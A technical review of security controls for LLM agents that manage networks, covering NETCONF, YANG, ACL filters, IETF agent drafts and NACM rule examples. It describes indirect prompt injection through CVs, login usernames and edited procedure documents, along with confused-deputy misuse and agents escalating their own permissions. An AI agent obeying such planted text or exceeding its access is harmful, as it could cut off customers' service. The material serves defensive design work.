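# Trust boundaries in network management systems that use LLM agents

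## How networks are managed and where an LLM agent meets other parties

Network management means monitoring the routers, switches and radio equipment that carry traffic, and changing their settings when a fault, an attack or a new customer requires it. An operator, the person responsible for the network, does most of this through a network management system (NMS), software that shows the condition of the devices and sends them configuration changes. Network companies are now connecting these systems to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal.

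*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of network automation into three eras. In the first, experts wrote scripts, alarm rules and fixed procedures, which made routine work repeatable but covered only what a team could write and maintain. The second brought programmable controllers and data analysis, which mostly optimised one domain at a time, such as traffic routing or a mobile network's energy use. In the third, language models interpret an operator's request, gather evidence from several systems and draft changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that none of these advances settles when a network company should let software change a live network. They therefore separate drafting a change from executing it, which they leave to controllers, verification software and authorisation rules outside the model.

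### Telemetry and configuration

Devices and services report their condition to the NMS as telemetry: logs, measurements and state data. *Network Telemetry Framework* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2022) defines telemetry broadly as any information from a network that helps someone see its state or decide on an action. In older systems, the NMS polls each device for its counters at intervals, while newer systems subscribe to a stream of updates from the device. Song and colleagues prefer subscriptions because infrequent polling is poorly suited to continuous monitoring. If the NMS polls every five minutes, a flood of traffic can run for almost five minutes before it appears in the collected counters. They also rule out collecting the contents of users' packets, to protect privacy. This closes one channel through which outside text could reach management software, though log messages, device names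 and interface descriptions still contain free text.

Configuration travels the other way, from the NMS to the device. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) defines the standard protocol for sending it. A client, typically the NMS or a script, opens a secure session with a server, typically the device, and sends requests in XML, a text format that encloses each value in named tags. The protocol separates configuration data, which a client can write, from state data such as counters and read-only status. Some devices also hold a candidate configuration, a draft that a client can edit without affecting traffic. The changes take effect when the client commits the draft to the running configuration.

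The YANG language defines the structure of this data. *The YANG 1.1 Data Modeling Language*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes a tree in which every node has a name and either a value or further nodes beneath it. Each value has a type, and a data model can also limit which values are allowed. For example, it can require a percentage to be between 0 and 100, or an interface's configured speed to be one of three words. It can also make a value read-only for clients, such as the number that gives the interface's observed speed. Ordinary software can check the limits on values. In an example from Enns and colleagues, a device returns an error for a maximum packet size of 25,000 because the permitted range is 256 to 9,192.

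A traffic filter shows what the data look like in practice. Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)*, treat a filter as an ordered list of rules, each with conditions that a packet must match and actions to take. The rule below, adapted from one of their examples, drops packets of one type from a block of addresses to a single host:

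```xml
<ace>
  <name>drop-udp-flood</name>
  <matches>
    <ipv4>
      <protocol>17</protocol>
      <source-ipv4-network>198.51.100.0/24</source-ipv4-network>
      <destination-ipv4-network>203.0.113.7/32</destination-ipv4-network>
    </ipv4>
  </matches>
  <actions>
    <forwarding>drop</forwarding>
  </actions>
</ace>
```

Protocol 17 is UDP, which sends packets without first setting up a connection. The suffix /24 covers 256 addresses and /32 covers exactly one. A device checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches, so this rule has no effect if an earlier, broader rule accepts the same packets. It also has no effect until someone attaches the list to an interface. Devices that support match counters then count the packets that each rule has matched. *Extensions to the YANG Data Model for Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Gonzalez de Dios, Barguil and colleagues, 2025)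 has since removed many of the model's original limitations.

A check against the YANG model would catch an impossible address such as 203.0.113.700, but it would accept 203.0.113.8, the address next to the intended host's. A valid but wrong address matters because a filter can cut people off. Jethanandani and colleagues warn that an intruder who can edit the list can deny service by blocking legitimate traffic.

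### What an LLM agent adds

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls a system agentic when it tracks its state across steps, selects tools and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. Its worked example is an online service that slows down after a routine software update. The agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as moving traffic elsewhere. Any change to the system goes through policy checks and then a trial on a small part of the service, with conditions for undoing it.

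A task agent is an LLM agent with one management task, such as fault diagnosis or traffic filtering. It reads telemetry and searches a retrieval store, a collection of manuals, procedures and past incidents from which software copies passages into the model's input. It also calls tools, such as a program that simulates the effect of a change. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a tool server offers and runs the tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents describe themselves to each other and hand over work. Finally, the task agent proposes a change or, if it has the authority, makes it.

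Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can use to read and write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. At the lowest level, an agent only retrieves and summarises information. At higher levels, it suggests queries and explanations, then drafts configuration changes. At the highest level, it submits changes and verifies the results in a continuous loop. The same language model could be used at any of these levels, since the levels differ in the software and permissions around the model.

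### Instructions and data in one text

The model inside an agent receives the developer's instructions, the operator's request, log extracts, manual pages and tool output as a single text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from all the text that came before.

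This allows prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction or as a reason to act. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, since the candidate had access only to a document that the system would later process, not to the system itself. Similarly, if a router's log of failed logins includes the user name that the caller typed, a stranger can put a sentence into the telemetry by trying to log in with that sentence as the user name.

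Database software has a problem that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to give priority to instructions, marking outside text as data, or screening the input for attacks, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. This argument is based on how models work, and only experiments can show how often an attack succeeds against a particular agent.

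David C finds a closer comparison in the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent with permission to change filters on every router would be a powerful deputy. The article mainly advises limiting what the agent can do through deterministic checks, which are tests by ordinary software that give the same result for the same input, and accepting that some injections will get through. It also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from changing anything after it had read a log line that a stranger could have written. Networks can hardly be managed without logs, so a workable version lets the agent propose a change but keeps the authority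 to apply it outside the agent.

### Five boundaries and five controls

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that should not rely on each other without checks. Network management had such boundaries long before language models. Enns and colleagues require a NETCONF client and device to authenticate each other over a connection that protects messages against alteration, eavesdropping and replay. They also require the device to enforce the client's permissions throughout the session. But the protocol treats the configuration inside a message as opaque data, so a request can come from the right client, arrive intact and still contain a harmful filter.

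An LLM agent brings five boundaries into play, which Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, name in a working draft for researchers in the field:

- between the agent and the NMS, where telemetry comes in and proposed changes go out
- between the agent and external tools, which receive requests and return results
- between one agent and another, where tasks, partial results and conclusions change hands
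- between retrieval stores and the model's input
- between the automated parts of the system and the human operator

Five controls apply at each of them.

| Control | Question | Example in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is asking? | The NMS opens a session for the filtering agent only after the agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key of its own. |
| Authorisation | What may they do? | The agent may read counters on every router but may propose filters only for routers at the network's edge. |
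| Validation | Is the content acceptable? | Software rejects a proposed filter if its destination covers more than the host under attack. |
| Integrity protection | Has anyone altered it? | A digital signature on a procedure document reveals any change since the responsible engineer approved it. |
| Audit | What goes on record? | A log entry links the operator's approval to the agent, its evidence and the command that ran. |

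NETCONF devices can already authorise actions using the NETCONF Access Control Model (NACM), a set of rules that define which users may read, change or execute what. The controls cannot replace one another. If an engineer signs a procedure that contains the wrong address, the document is authentic and unaltered, but validation is needed to find the error. Validation requires someone to have written down what an acceptable filter is.

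### A flood against 203.0.113.7

A distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle, crosses all five boundaries. Suppose the target is a customer's server at 203.0.113.7, an address the IETF reserves for examples. Counters on an edge router show UDP traffic to the server rising from 2,000 to 900,000 packets per second.

The NMS passes these figures across the boundary between NMS and agent to a task agent for traffic filtering. If someone has tampered with the router or planted text in its logs, the agent starts with false information. The agent then searches the retrieval store for the company's procedure on floods, and a passage from it crosses into the model's input, so anyone who can edit the procedure can influence the filter.

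The agent next asks a second task agent, which handles fault diagnosis, where the packets come from. The answer, 198.51.100.0/24, crosses the boundary between agents. The filtering agent cannot tell from the answer whether the diagnosis agent worked it out from sound measurements or took it from a log line that the attacker wrote. The filtering agent drafts a drop rule and sends it to an external simulation tool to find out what else the rule would block. Both directions of this exchange concern the company, because the request discloses details of the network's layout and the reply becomes part of the model's input.

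Finally, the agent shows an operator the rule, its reasons and the simulation result. The operator may know something the counters don't show, for example that an important customer sends legitimate UDP traffic from 198.51.100.0/24. Cui and colleagues give customer exceptions as one reason for human review of such filters. But the operator is working during an attack and relies largely on what the agent has chosen to present. If the operator approves the rule, the NMS sends it to the router over NETCONF, so the command crosses the first boundary again, this time in the opposite direction. The router's count of matched packets then shows how much traffic the filter is catching.

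Small errors in the rule have large effects. If the destination used /24 instead of /32, the rule would drop UDP traffic from the source block to 256 addresses. Without its source and protocol conditions, it would drop all traffic to 203.0.113.7 and make the server unreachable, which was the attacker's goal.

### Direct and transferred evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how well the controls work at these boundaries. Architecture proposals describe what their designers think a system should contain, and protocol specifications define what conforming software must do, but neither shows how an agent behaves. Attack experiments give agents false or hostile content and measure how often the agents act on it. Tests of safeguards measure how many bad changes a check stops, and the better ones also measure how many good changes it stops. Studies of human reviewers examine what people notice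 when they approve a machine's work. Reports from live systems describe what happens in real use, and are usually written by the company that runs the system.

Much of this evidence comes from agents outside networking. Direct evidence is a result from an LLM agent, or a component of one, on a network management task. Transferred evidence is a result from agents in other fields that is applied to network management by argument, without a test. Bilal and colleagues draw a similar line in a review of 185 records, although their direct category also includes agents for cloud services and other IT operations. They put standards and studies of operational mechanisms that need not involve a language model in two separate groups. They point out that a conventional network verifier can justify a check on proposed changes without showing that any LLM agent has used that check successfully. They found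 comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configuration.

An LLM processes instructions and data together, so there is good reason to expect prompt injection in a network agent as much as in a recruitment system. Attack success rates are less transferable because they depend on the agent's tools, the form in which telemetry enters its input, and the checks a proposed change must pass before it reaches a router. A rate measured on an e-mail assistant could therefore be too high or too low for the agent that filters traffic to 203.0.113.7.

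## What architecture proposals and official guidance require

Engineers at network companies, equipment makers and universities have published several designs for connecting LLM agents to live networks. None of the documents reports an experiment in which the proposed checks stopped a harmful change.

All of these designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless it is replaced, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. The framework by Cui and colleagues, which names the five boundaries, is an individual draft, meaning no IETF or research group has adopted it. It dates from 1 July 2026 and expires on 2 January 2027. Its predecessor, *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), briefly had the status of a research-group document because of an erroneous submission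 and a co-chair's mistaken approval.

### From telemetry to approval

Cui and colleagues place a series of modules between the existing NMS and the operator. In the flood against 203.0.113.7, an enhanced telemetry module would fetch the router's counters from the NMS and look up the matching YANG model or device manual in a knowledge base. It would label each value with a description and its position in the YANG tree, so the language model would receive 900,000 as a packet rate on a particular interface. The module also shortens the XML, for example by deleting closing tags. But a closing tag marks where a free-text field such as an interface description ends, so a developer who deletes it needs another way to mark that text as data.

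A retrieval module then adds passages from sources the network company has chosen, such as its flood procedure. It should record each document's identifier, version, time and scope so the operator can see what influenced the recommendation.

The task agent consists of a general-purpose language model, a prompt and, optionally, extra weights tuned for the task. A management module creates the agent, gives it a goal, credentials and permissions, and assigns a session identifier that connects later log entries. An operator's request, an automated policy or a larger workflow can start this process, so an agent may begin work before anyone knows about it. The agent can call tools such as Batfish, a program that verifies network configurations. Cui and colleagues accept any protocol for tool calls that authenticates access, checks the structure of inputs and outputs, passes on errors and links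 each tool result to the recommendation it supported.

Software must then validate the draft filter against the YANG model, and an access control module must refuse any operation outside the agent's permissions. For access control, Cui and colleagues propose NACM, with each task agent registered as a separate user. If either check fails, a feedback module sends the agent a description of the error so that it can correct the filter, and an agent misled by an attacker would receive the same help.

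Finally, the operator sees the filter, the reasons for it, a confidence score (for example from 0 to 100) and a projection of what will happen if nobody acts. The operator can approve, reject, modify or defer the change, and the log records the decision and the command that actually ran. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a confidence score alone is not enough for such decisions, and they don't specify how to calculate one.

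A filter with a /24 destination instead of a /32 would pass both checks if the agent had permission to write filters on that router. A simulation or the operator would have to catch the mistake.

### The measures in the Cui framework's security section

Cui and colleagues list the assets an attacker might want to alter or steal: network configuration, telemetry, knowledge bases, prompts, tuned weights, agents' credentials and audit records. They call for all five controls at all five boundaries but group their specific measures by risk, so the reader has to work out which boundary each measure protects.

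To counter prompt injection and poisoned documents, developers should separate outside text from instructions, label the role of each piece of text, clean the input and verify that retrieved documents are unaltered. These measures apply wherever telemetry, retrieved passages or other agents' messages enter the model's input. The framework adds sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs) and human confirmation of high-risk calls at the boundary with tools, and simulation of the proposed change at the boundary with the NMS.

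Each proposed change should carry a risk level for the operator, based on the change's scope, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policy, how often similar changes had to be undone, and the confidence score. Including the confidence score is questionable because the module that proposes the change also produces the score. If planted text made the agent both wrong and very confident, the high score could lower the risk level assigned to the bad change.

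Cui and colleagues also warn that an attacker could overload the agents with requests or telemetry events. They recommend quotas, rate limits, caps on the length of the model's reasoning, and circuit breakers that halt a runaway process. The flood could cause this overload with no extra effort by the attacker if rising counters on many routers each triggered a new task agent. Authentication and validation would not prevent it, since every request would be genuine and well formed.

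### An agent registry and an authorisation server

*Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on agents that work together. In this design, one network agent divides a goal into tasks for several task agents and tests proposed changes on a digital twin, a simulation of the real network. A central service called the agent fabric keeps a registry of all agents, checks their identities, monitors them and holds the knowledge base.

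An authorisation server in the fabric issues credentials for exchanges between agents. Suppose the filtering agent has to query the diagnosis agent about the source of the flood. It first fetches the diagnosis agent's Agent Card, a file listing that agent's identity, capabilities and accepted login methods. It then obtains a token that proves its own identity and permissions, typically through OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving programs limited access. The filtering agent sends its query over an encrypted connection, and the diagnosis agent's server validates the token and checks whether the filtering agent's role permits the task. Status updates carry the task's identifier, and the result goes only to the verified requester.

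This exchange verifies who is asking and protects the messages in transit. It would still securely deliver the answer 198.51.100.0/24 if the diagnosis agent had copied it from the attacker's log line. Wu, Zhou and colleagues recognise that one agent's false output can disrupt another's reasoning, and they call for a second verification of AI-generated knowledge, but they don't specify who or what should perform it.

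They also describe a confused deputy problem, in which an engineer whose account covers only fault diagnosis could make changes that the account does not permit by using an agent that can also optimise traffic. The network agent should therefore check the user's identity and permissions against predefined rules before it interprets the request. Ordinary software would have to make this check, because a cleverly worded request might cause a language model to skip it.

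For high-risk operations, the architecture adds stricter rules:

- Every change request needs fresh authentication, whether it comes from a person or an agent.
- Bulk deletions and changes to core routes need approval from a second privileged account.
- A risky configuration goes first to a very small part of the network, and the system undoes it within milliseconds if measurements look abnormal.

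The last of these looks unrealistic where telemetry arrives seconds or minutes apart, because the system can't react to a measurement it hasn't received.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues also point out that language models often struggle with large YANG models, some of which exceed the input limit. There is no standard way to present YANG data through MCP, so developers write separate connecting software for each vendor's equipment. Each connector adds another place where a correct value can be misinterpreted.

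This version of the architecture expired on 22 November 2026. A revision, *AI Agent architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026), is valid until 1 March 2027. It drops the keywords that mark requirements in IETF documents and moves the registry and the token exchange to appendices as examples. The authorisation server is therefore an example of how a company might secure its agents rather than a requirement.

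### Why existing identity management falls short

*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the systems network companies already use to give people and programs accounts and permissions are insufficient for agents. These systems were built for human users and predictable programs, whose accounts an administrator could set up in advance. Management software, however, may create an agent during an incident and change its capabilities while it runs. The agent may then pass part of its task, and some of its authority, to another agent.

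Fixed permissions cause problems even for a single agent. If the filtering agent may change only the edge routers in one city, it can't filter all of a flood that arrives through three cities. To avoid this, administrators may give the agent access to every edge router from the start. It then has that access during small incidents too, when an attacker could exploit it by planting a line in the logs.

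Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues describe several remedies in use or under development. Current good practice is to issue credentials that cover one task and expire quickly. A company can also make access depend on circumstances, such as the sensitivity of the data or the country where they are stored. A newer approach gives each agent a trust score that rises when the agent follows policy and drops sharply when it breaks a rule. Trust scores are vulnerable to prompt injection, because an agent with months of good conduct would have its widest access when it first read a malicious instruction.

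None of these remedies determines how much authority an agent should receive when another agent gives it a task. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues find no consistent approach to this in current frameworks. They do not specify one themselves, and they exclude the definition and management of agent identity from their document.

They also doubt that predefined, deterministic rules can reliably constrain agents whose reasoning varies from one run to the next. This is too pessimistic about individual actions, because a rule that rejects any filter with a destination wider than /32 works the same way whatever reasoning produced the filter. Their objection is stronger for sequences of actions, because most safeguards examine one input or output at a time. An agent could submit 256 single-address filters that together block the whole /24 network the rule was meant to protect.

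The same document calls it impractical to constantly escalate decisions to humans at the speed and volume of agent activity, while Cui and colleagues give human approvers final authority over high-impact changes.

*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli et al., 2026) requires that a company be able to limit an agent to particular devices, tools and even single nodes in a YANG tree. The company must also be able to tighten those limits as conditions change, for example from read-write to read-only access. A supervisor must have a stop signal that doesn't depend on the language model, so that it still works when the model is stuck in a loop. The supervisor must also be able to undo one step, a whole task or every change from a series of related tasks.

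These two documents share four authors. Three of them also worked on the digital-twin architecture: Qin Wu of Huawei and Luis Contreras of Telefonica as authors, and Qiufang Ma of Huawei as a contributor. Agreement among the three drafts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

### Rules for AI that changes devices directly

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) covers a more dangerous arrangement, in which software changes a router without a person approving each action. Smith and Pai work at Arrcus, a networking company, and base their proposals on experience with such systems in live networks, but give no figures from it. The draft contains two different expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, and both have passed.

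Smith and Pai give the language model no direct access to the device. A conventional program collects telemetry, detects an anomaly and sends a structured description to the model, which returns a structured proposal. The program discards any proposed action that is not in a registry its developers fixed in advance. The action must also appear on the operator's allow list, and a block list overrides both. Some targets, including the interfaces that engineers use to manage the router, are permanently off limits.

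By default, the program may make up to five changes an hour and up to three to the same target in 24 hours. The recommended maximums are 20 an hour and five to the same target. Before each change, the program saves the target's current state, and it makes no change if the save fails. Afterwards it collects fresh measurements and restores the saved state if the problem remains or gets worse. It stops making changes whenever it cannot reach the model, notify a person or write to its audit log.

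These rules forbid the agent to create or modify access control lists, so it could not install the filter for 203.0.113.7. It would alert a person, and the customer's server would remain under attack until that person responded. Smith and Pai accept such delays because they judge that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one.

An attacker could still exploit the default settings, which allow medium-risk actions such as switching an interface on or off. If the operator has enabled automatic changes and put this action on the allow list, planted text could lead the model to propose switching off a healthy customer interface. The proposal would name one permitted target and stay within the hourly limit. The program should restore the interface when fresh measurements show no improvement, but the customer would lose service until then.

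An attacker could also exploit the safeguards. The program makes no changes when two or more critical anomalies suggest that routers are recalculating their paths, because intervening then could make an outage worse. Someone able to cause those anomalies could therefore keep the program from making repairs.

### Guidance from NIST and TM Forum

Official guidance for agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST invited comments on the proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, until 2 April. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (with SI in place of AI), NIST offers a summary of the comments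 and says it will review further feedback on a rolling basis.

Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues consider existing identity management insufficient, but the short-lived credentials they describe as good practice rely on established standards such as OAuth. Their view is therefore closer to NIST's starting point than it seems. Those standards can limit what a token permits and for how long, but someone still has to decide how much of the filtering agent's authority a second agent should receive.

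NIST also plans overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. Its wider AI Agent Standards Initiative covers interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's listening sessions on AI deployment seek views from finance, health care and education. Telecommunications is not among those sectors, so questions about routers and network filters may receive less attention.

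TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies and their suppliers, has specified A2A-T, a version of the A2A protocol for telecoms. Wu, Zhou and colleagues propose using it for communication between agents, within one network and across several. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues list a TM Forum draft on intervention and control for agents.

### What the proposals cover and what they omit

The table gives one or two specific measures for each control at each boundary. It leaves out Cui and colleagues' general call for all five controls everywhere, which would fill every cell. "Empty" marks a need for which none of the table's four designs specifies a measure.

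| Boundary | Authentication | Authorisation | Validation | Integrity protection | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and NMS | Cui and colleagues: a separate identity for each task agent | Ma and colleagues: permissions for single YANG nodes; Smith and Pai: allow list | Cui and colleagues: YANG check and simulation | Ma and colleagues: integrity check on network data | Smith and Pai: device state before and after each change |
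| Agent and tools | Cui and colleagues: authenticated access | Ma and colleagues: limits on which tools an agent may use | Cui and colleagues: structure checks on inputs and outputs | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: encrypted connections. **Empty** for changes to the tool itself | Cui and colleagues: link between tool result and recommendation |
| Agent and agent | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: token before any task | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: permission for each task by role | Ma and colleagues: check on requests from other agents | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: message authentication | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: signed logs |
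| Retrieval store and model | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: authenticated access to agent memory | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: least privilege for reading data. **Empty** for editing documents | Cui and colleagues: cleaning and labelling of text | Cui and colleagues: check that documents are unaltered | Cui and colleagues: document identifier, version and time |
| Automated parts and operator | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: identity check on the person making a request | Wu, Zhou and colleagues: second approval for the riskiest changes | Ma and colleagues: comparison of the configuration with the operator's request | Smith and Pai: check for altered governance rules. **Empty** for approved changes | Cui and colleagues: operator's decision and final command |

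Smith and Pai contribute nothing to the rows on other agents and retrieval stores because their design has neither.

The gap at the retrieval store concerns who may edit its documents. Suppose a contractor with editing rights changes the flood procedure to recommend a /24 destination. The store saves the new version, the integrity check finds no tampering, and the audit log records the correct version number. All three controls work, but the agent still receives bad advice. To prevent this, the company needs a rule about who may change a procedure and who must approve the change.

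At the operator boundary, nothing ties an approval to the exact command that the NMS sends. An operator could approve a filter for 203.0.113.7/32 while a faulty or compromised component sends one for 203.0.113.0/24. Cui and colleagues propose an audit record that includes the final command, so an investigator could discover the difference afterwards. To stop the wrong filter, the operator's software could sign the approved text and the NMS could reject any command that doesn't match it.

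External tools have a similar problem. If the supplier changes the simulation program after the network company has approved it, the agent can still reach the right server over an encrypted connection and receive a correctly formatted answer, but that answer may wrongly state that the filter affects no other customers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues recommend signed inventories of the components inside an agent, but they do not extend this to the tools it calls.

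Some of the safeguards in the filled cells are also weaker than they seem. The integrity check that Ma and colleagues require can reveal that someone altered a log after the router wrote it, but it can't detect a malicious user name that the router recorded accurately during a failed login. The designs also call for validation without defining an acceptable traffic filter, so each company has to write those rules for its own network.

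The five boundaries also leave out the company that runs the language model. Cui and colleagues treat the model as a component of the management system, whereas Smith and Pai treat it as an external service that receives data about the network and could return malicious proposals if compromised. Smith and Pai recommend encrypting connections, sending only the telemetry needed for the analysis, and agreeing with the provider on how it handles data. A network company that runs a model on its own computers avoids sending that data out, but has to protect the model's weights and serving software.

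## Access rules between the agent and the management system

Before a router applies a filter that arrives over NETCONF, it identifies the user who opened the session and checks whether that user may make the change. The standards for both checks predate LLM agents and apply equally to engineers, scripts and agents. They define each step, so a reader can work out how a conforming router would respond to an agent's request, although individual products may deviate.

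### How a session gets its username

NETCONF relies on the secure connection beneath it to authenticate the client. That connection must supply a username, to which Enns and colleagues attach the client's permissions. All NETCONF software must support Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for encrypted logins. *Using the NETCONF Protocol over Secure Shell (SSH)* (Wasserman, 2011) describes how the client and router exchange keys, the client logs in as a user, and the SSH software passes the username to NETCONF unchanged. The SSH software may first translate the login into one of the router's system accounts, but the standard does not cover this translation. Depending on the product, two agents with different logins could therefore end up with the same username.

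*Using the NETCONF Protocol over Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Badra, Luchuk and Schoenwaelder, 2015) defines an alternative in which client and router identify themselves with certificates. The router keeps an ordered list that links certificates to usernames. An entry can refer to a single certificate or to a certification authority, the body that issues certificates. If an entry refers to an authority, the router can read the username from the client's certificate. A company can then create an agent, issue it a certificate and let it log in without first adding it to every router. The document recommends that such an authority issue certificates only for NETCONF access. Otherwise, a certificate issued to a web server, for example, would also let the server open a session on the router.

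### How NACM decides a request

Bierman and Bjorklund (2018), in *Network Configuration Access Control Model*, define the access rules. The router decides separately about the operation and the data. To add a filter entry, a client uses an operation called `edit-config`, so the router first decides whether the user may execute `edit-config` at all, and then whether the user may create that particular entry. Both decisions follow the same steps:

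1. If an administrator has switched NACM off, or the session is an emergency recovery session, the router permits the request.
2. The router looks up the user's groups in its own configuration. By default, it adds any groups that the login service reports, such as a RADIUS server, which manages accounts centrally.
3. It goes through the rule lists in order and skips those for groups to which the user doesn't belong.
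4. Within each remaining list, it looks for a rule that matches the operation or data and the kind of access: create, read, update, delete or execute. A rule for one point in the YANG tree also covers everything beneath that point.
5. The first matching rule decides, and the router ignores all later ones.
6. If no rule matches, the default settings decide.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
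| `enable-nacm` | true | The router enforces the rules. |
| `enable-external-groups` | true | Groups from the login service count. |
| `read-default` | permit | Without a matching rule, the user can read the data. |
| `write-default` | deny | Without a matching rule, the user can't create, update or delete data. |
| `exec-default` | permit | Without a matching rule, the user can execute the operation. |

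Although the execute default is permissive, the router denies `kill-session`, which ends another user's session, and `delete-config`, which deletes a stored configuration, unless a rule permits them. The designer of a YANG model can also tag sensitive data so that the router denies writes, or all access, whatever the defaults are. The access rules themselves have the tag that denies all access.

These defaults give a new agent more access than an administrator might expect. If the agent isn't in a group, the router skips all the rule lists, even those that apply to every group. The agent can then read nearly the whole configuration and execute most operations, though it can't write. Bierman and Bjorklund warn that even a user without write access can disrupt management by locking the configuration. If an agent locked it during the flood and then got stuck in a loop, engineers couldn't install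 a filter until the lock was released. They could end the agent's session only if a rule let them execute `kill-session`.

### A rule list for the filtering agent

Suppose an engineer has created an access list called `agent-flood` on an edge router and attached it to the interface where the flood enters. The filtering agent logs in as `filter-agent-7`, a member of the group `filter-agents`. It needs to read traffic counters and edit the entries in its own list. Five rules, in this order, come close to that:

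| Rule | Path in the YANG tree | Access | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hide-descriptions` | `/interfaces/interface/description` | read | deny |
| `read-interfaces` | `/interfaces` | read | permit |
| `edit-own-entries` | `/acls/acl[name='agent-flood']/aces` | create, update, delete | permit |
| `read-lists` | `/acls` | read | permit |
| `deny-rest` | `/` | create, read, update, delete | deny |

In the router's configuration, the rule for editing looks like this, apart from a declaration of the prefix `acl`:

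```xml
<rule>
  <name>edit-own-entries</name>
  <path>/acl:acls/acl:acl[acl:name='agent-flood']/acl:aces</path>
  <access-operations>create update delete</access-operations>
  <action>permit</action>
</rule>
```

The `read-interfaces` rule lets the agent read the whole `/interfaces` branch, not just the counters beneath it. Under NACM, when a user may not read a node, the router leaves out that node and everything beneath it, so a rule that opened only the counters would return nothing. The `hide-descriptions` rule comes before `read-interfaces` and blocks the interface descriptions, where someone could plant text for the model. This also keeps useful information from the agent, because descriptions often tell engineers which customer is connected.

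As a similar side effect, `read-lists` lets the agent read every access list on the router. Jethanandani and colleagues warn that knowing the active filters helps an attacker design traffic that gets past them. An administrator could add rules that hide the other lists.

`deny-rest` replaces the permissive default for reading. It also stops later rule lists from giving the agent more access to data, which matters because one user can belong to several groups. It doesn't affect earlier lists, so if a list for administrators came first and the login service reported the agent as an administrator, none of these five rules would apply.

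The list contains no rules about operations, so the agent can execute `edit-config` by default. It can also execute `lock` and any operation the manufacturer has added, which may have undocumented side effects. A more careful administrator would permit the few operations the agent needs and deny the rest.

### Four requests

The agent now sends four requests. The router permits `edit-config` each time, so the answer depends on the data.

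| Request | Data it would write | Deciding rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an entry that drops UDP traffic to 203.0.113.7/32 | an entry in `agent-flood` | `edit-own-entries` | permit |
| Attach `agent-flood` to another interface | `/acls/attachment-points` | `deny-rest` | deny |
| Change the agent's own access rules | `/nacm` | `deny-rest` | deny |
| Add an entry that drops all traffic to 203.0.113.0/24 | an entry in `agent-flood` | `edit-own-entries` | permit |

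The router can reject the new attachment because the access-list model stores attachments in a separate branch from the filter entries. An agent with write access to all of `/acls` could attach its list to any interface.

The router would reject the change to the access rules even without `deny-rest`, because of the tag on `/nacm`. But the tag applies only when no rule matches. In one of Bierman and Bjorklund's examples, a single rule gives administrators access to everything, so an agent in the administrator group could rewrite its own permissions.

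The router permits both the /24 filter and the correct one because each request creates an entry in the same list, and NACM checks only the location of the data and the kind of access. A rule's path can name the list, but it can't require the destination to be a single address. The /24 filter would therefore block traffic to all 256 addresses, including the server the agent was meant to protect, without breaking any access rule. Catching it requires a separate check on the values.

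An administrator can turn some limits on values into limits on paths. For example, an engineer could prepare an entry with the destination 203.0.113.7/32 and a harmless placeholder as the source, then let the agent update only the source. The agent could no longer widen the destination, but it could still set the source to 0.0.0.0/0, which means every address, and so block all UDP traffic to the server. The engineer would also need to prepare an entry for each customer before an attack.

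### Effects that the rules don't catch

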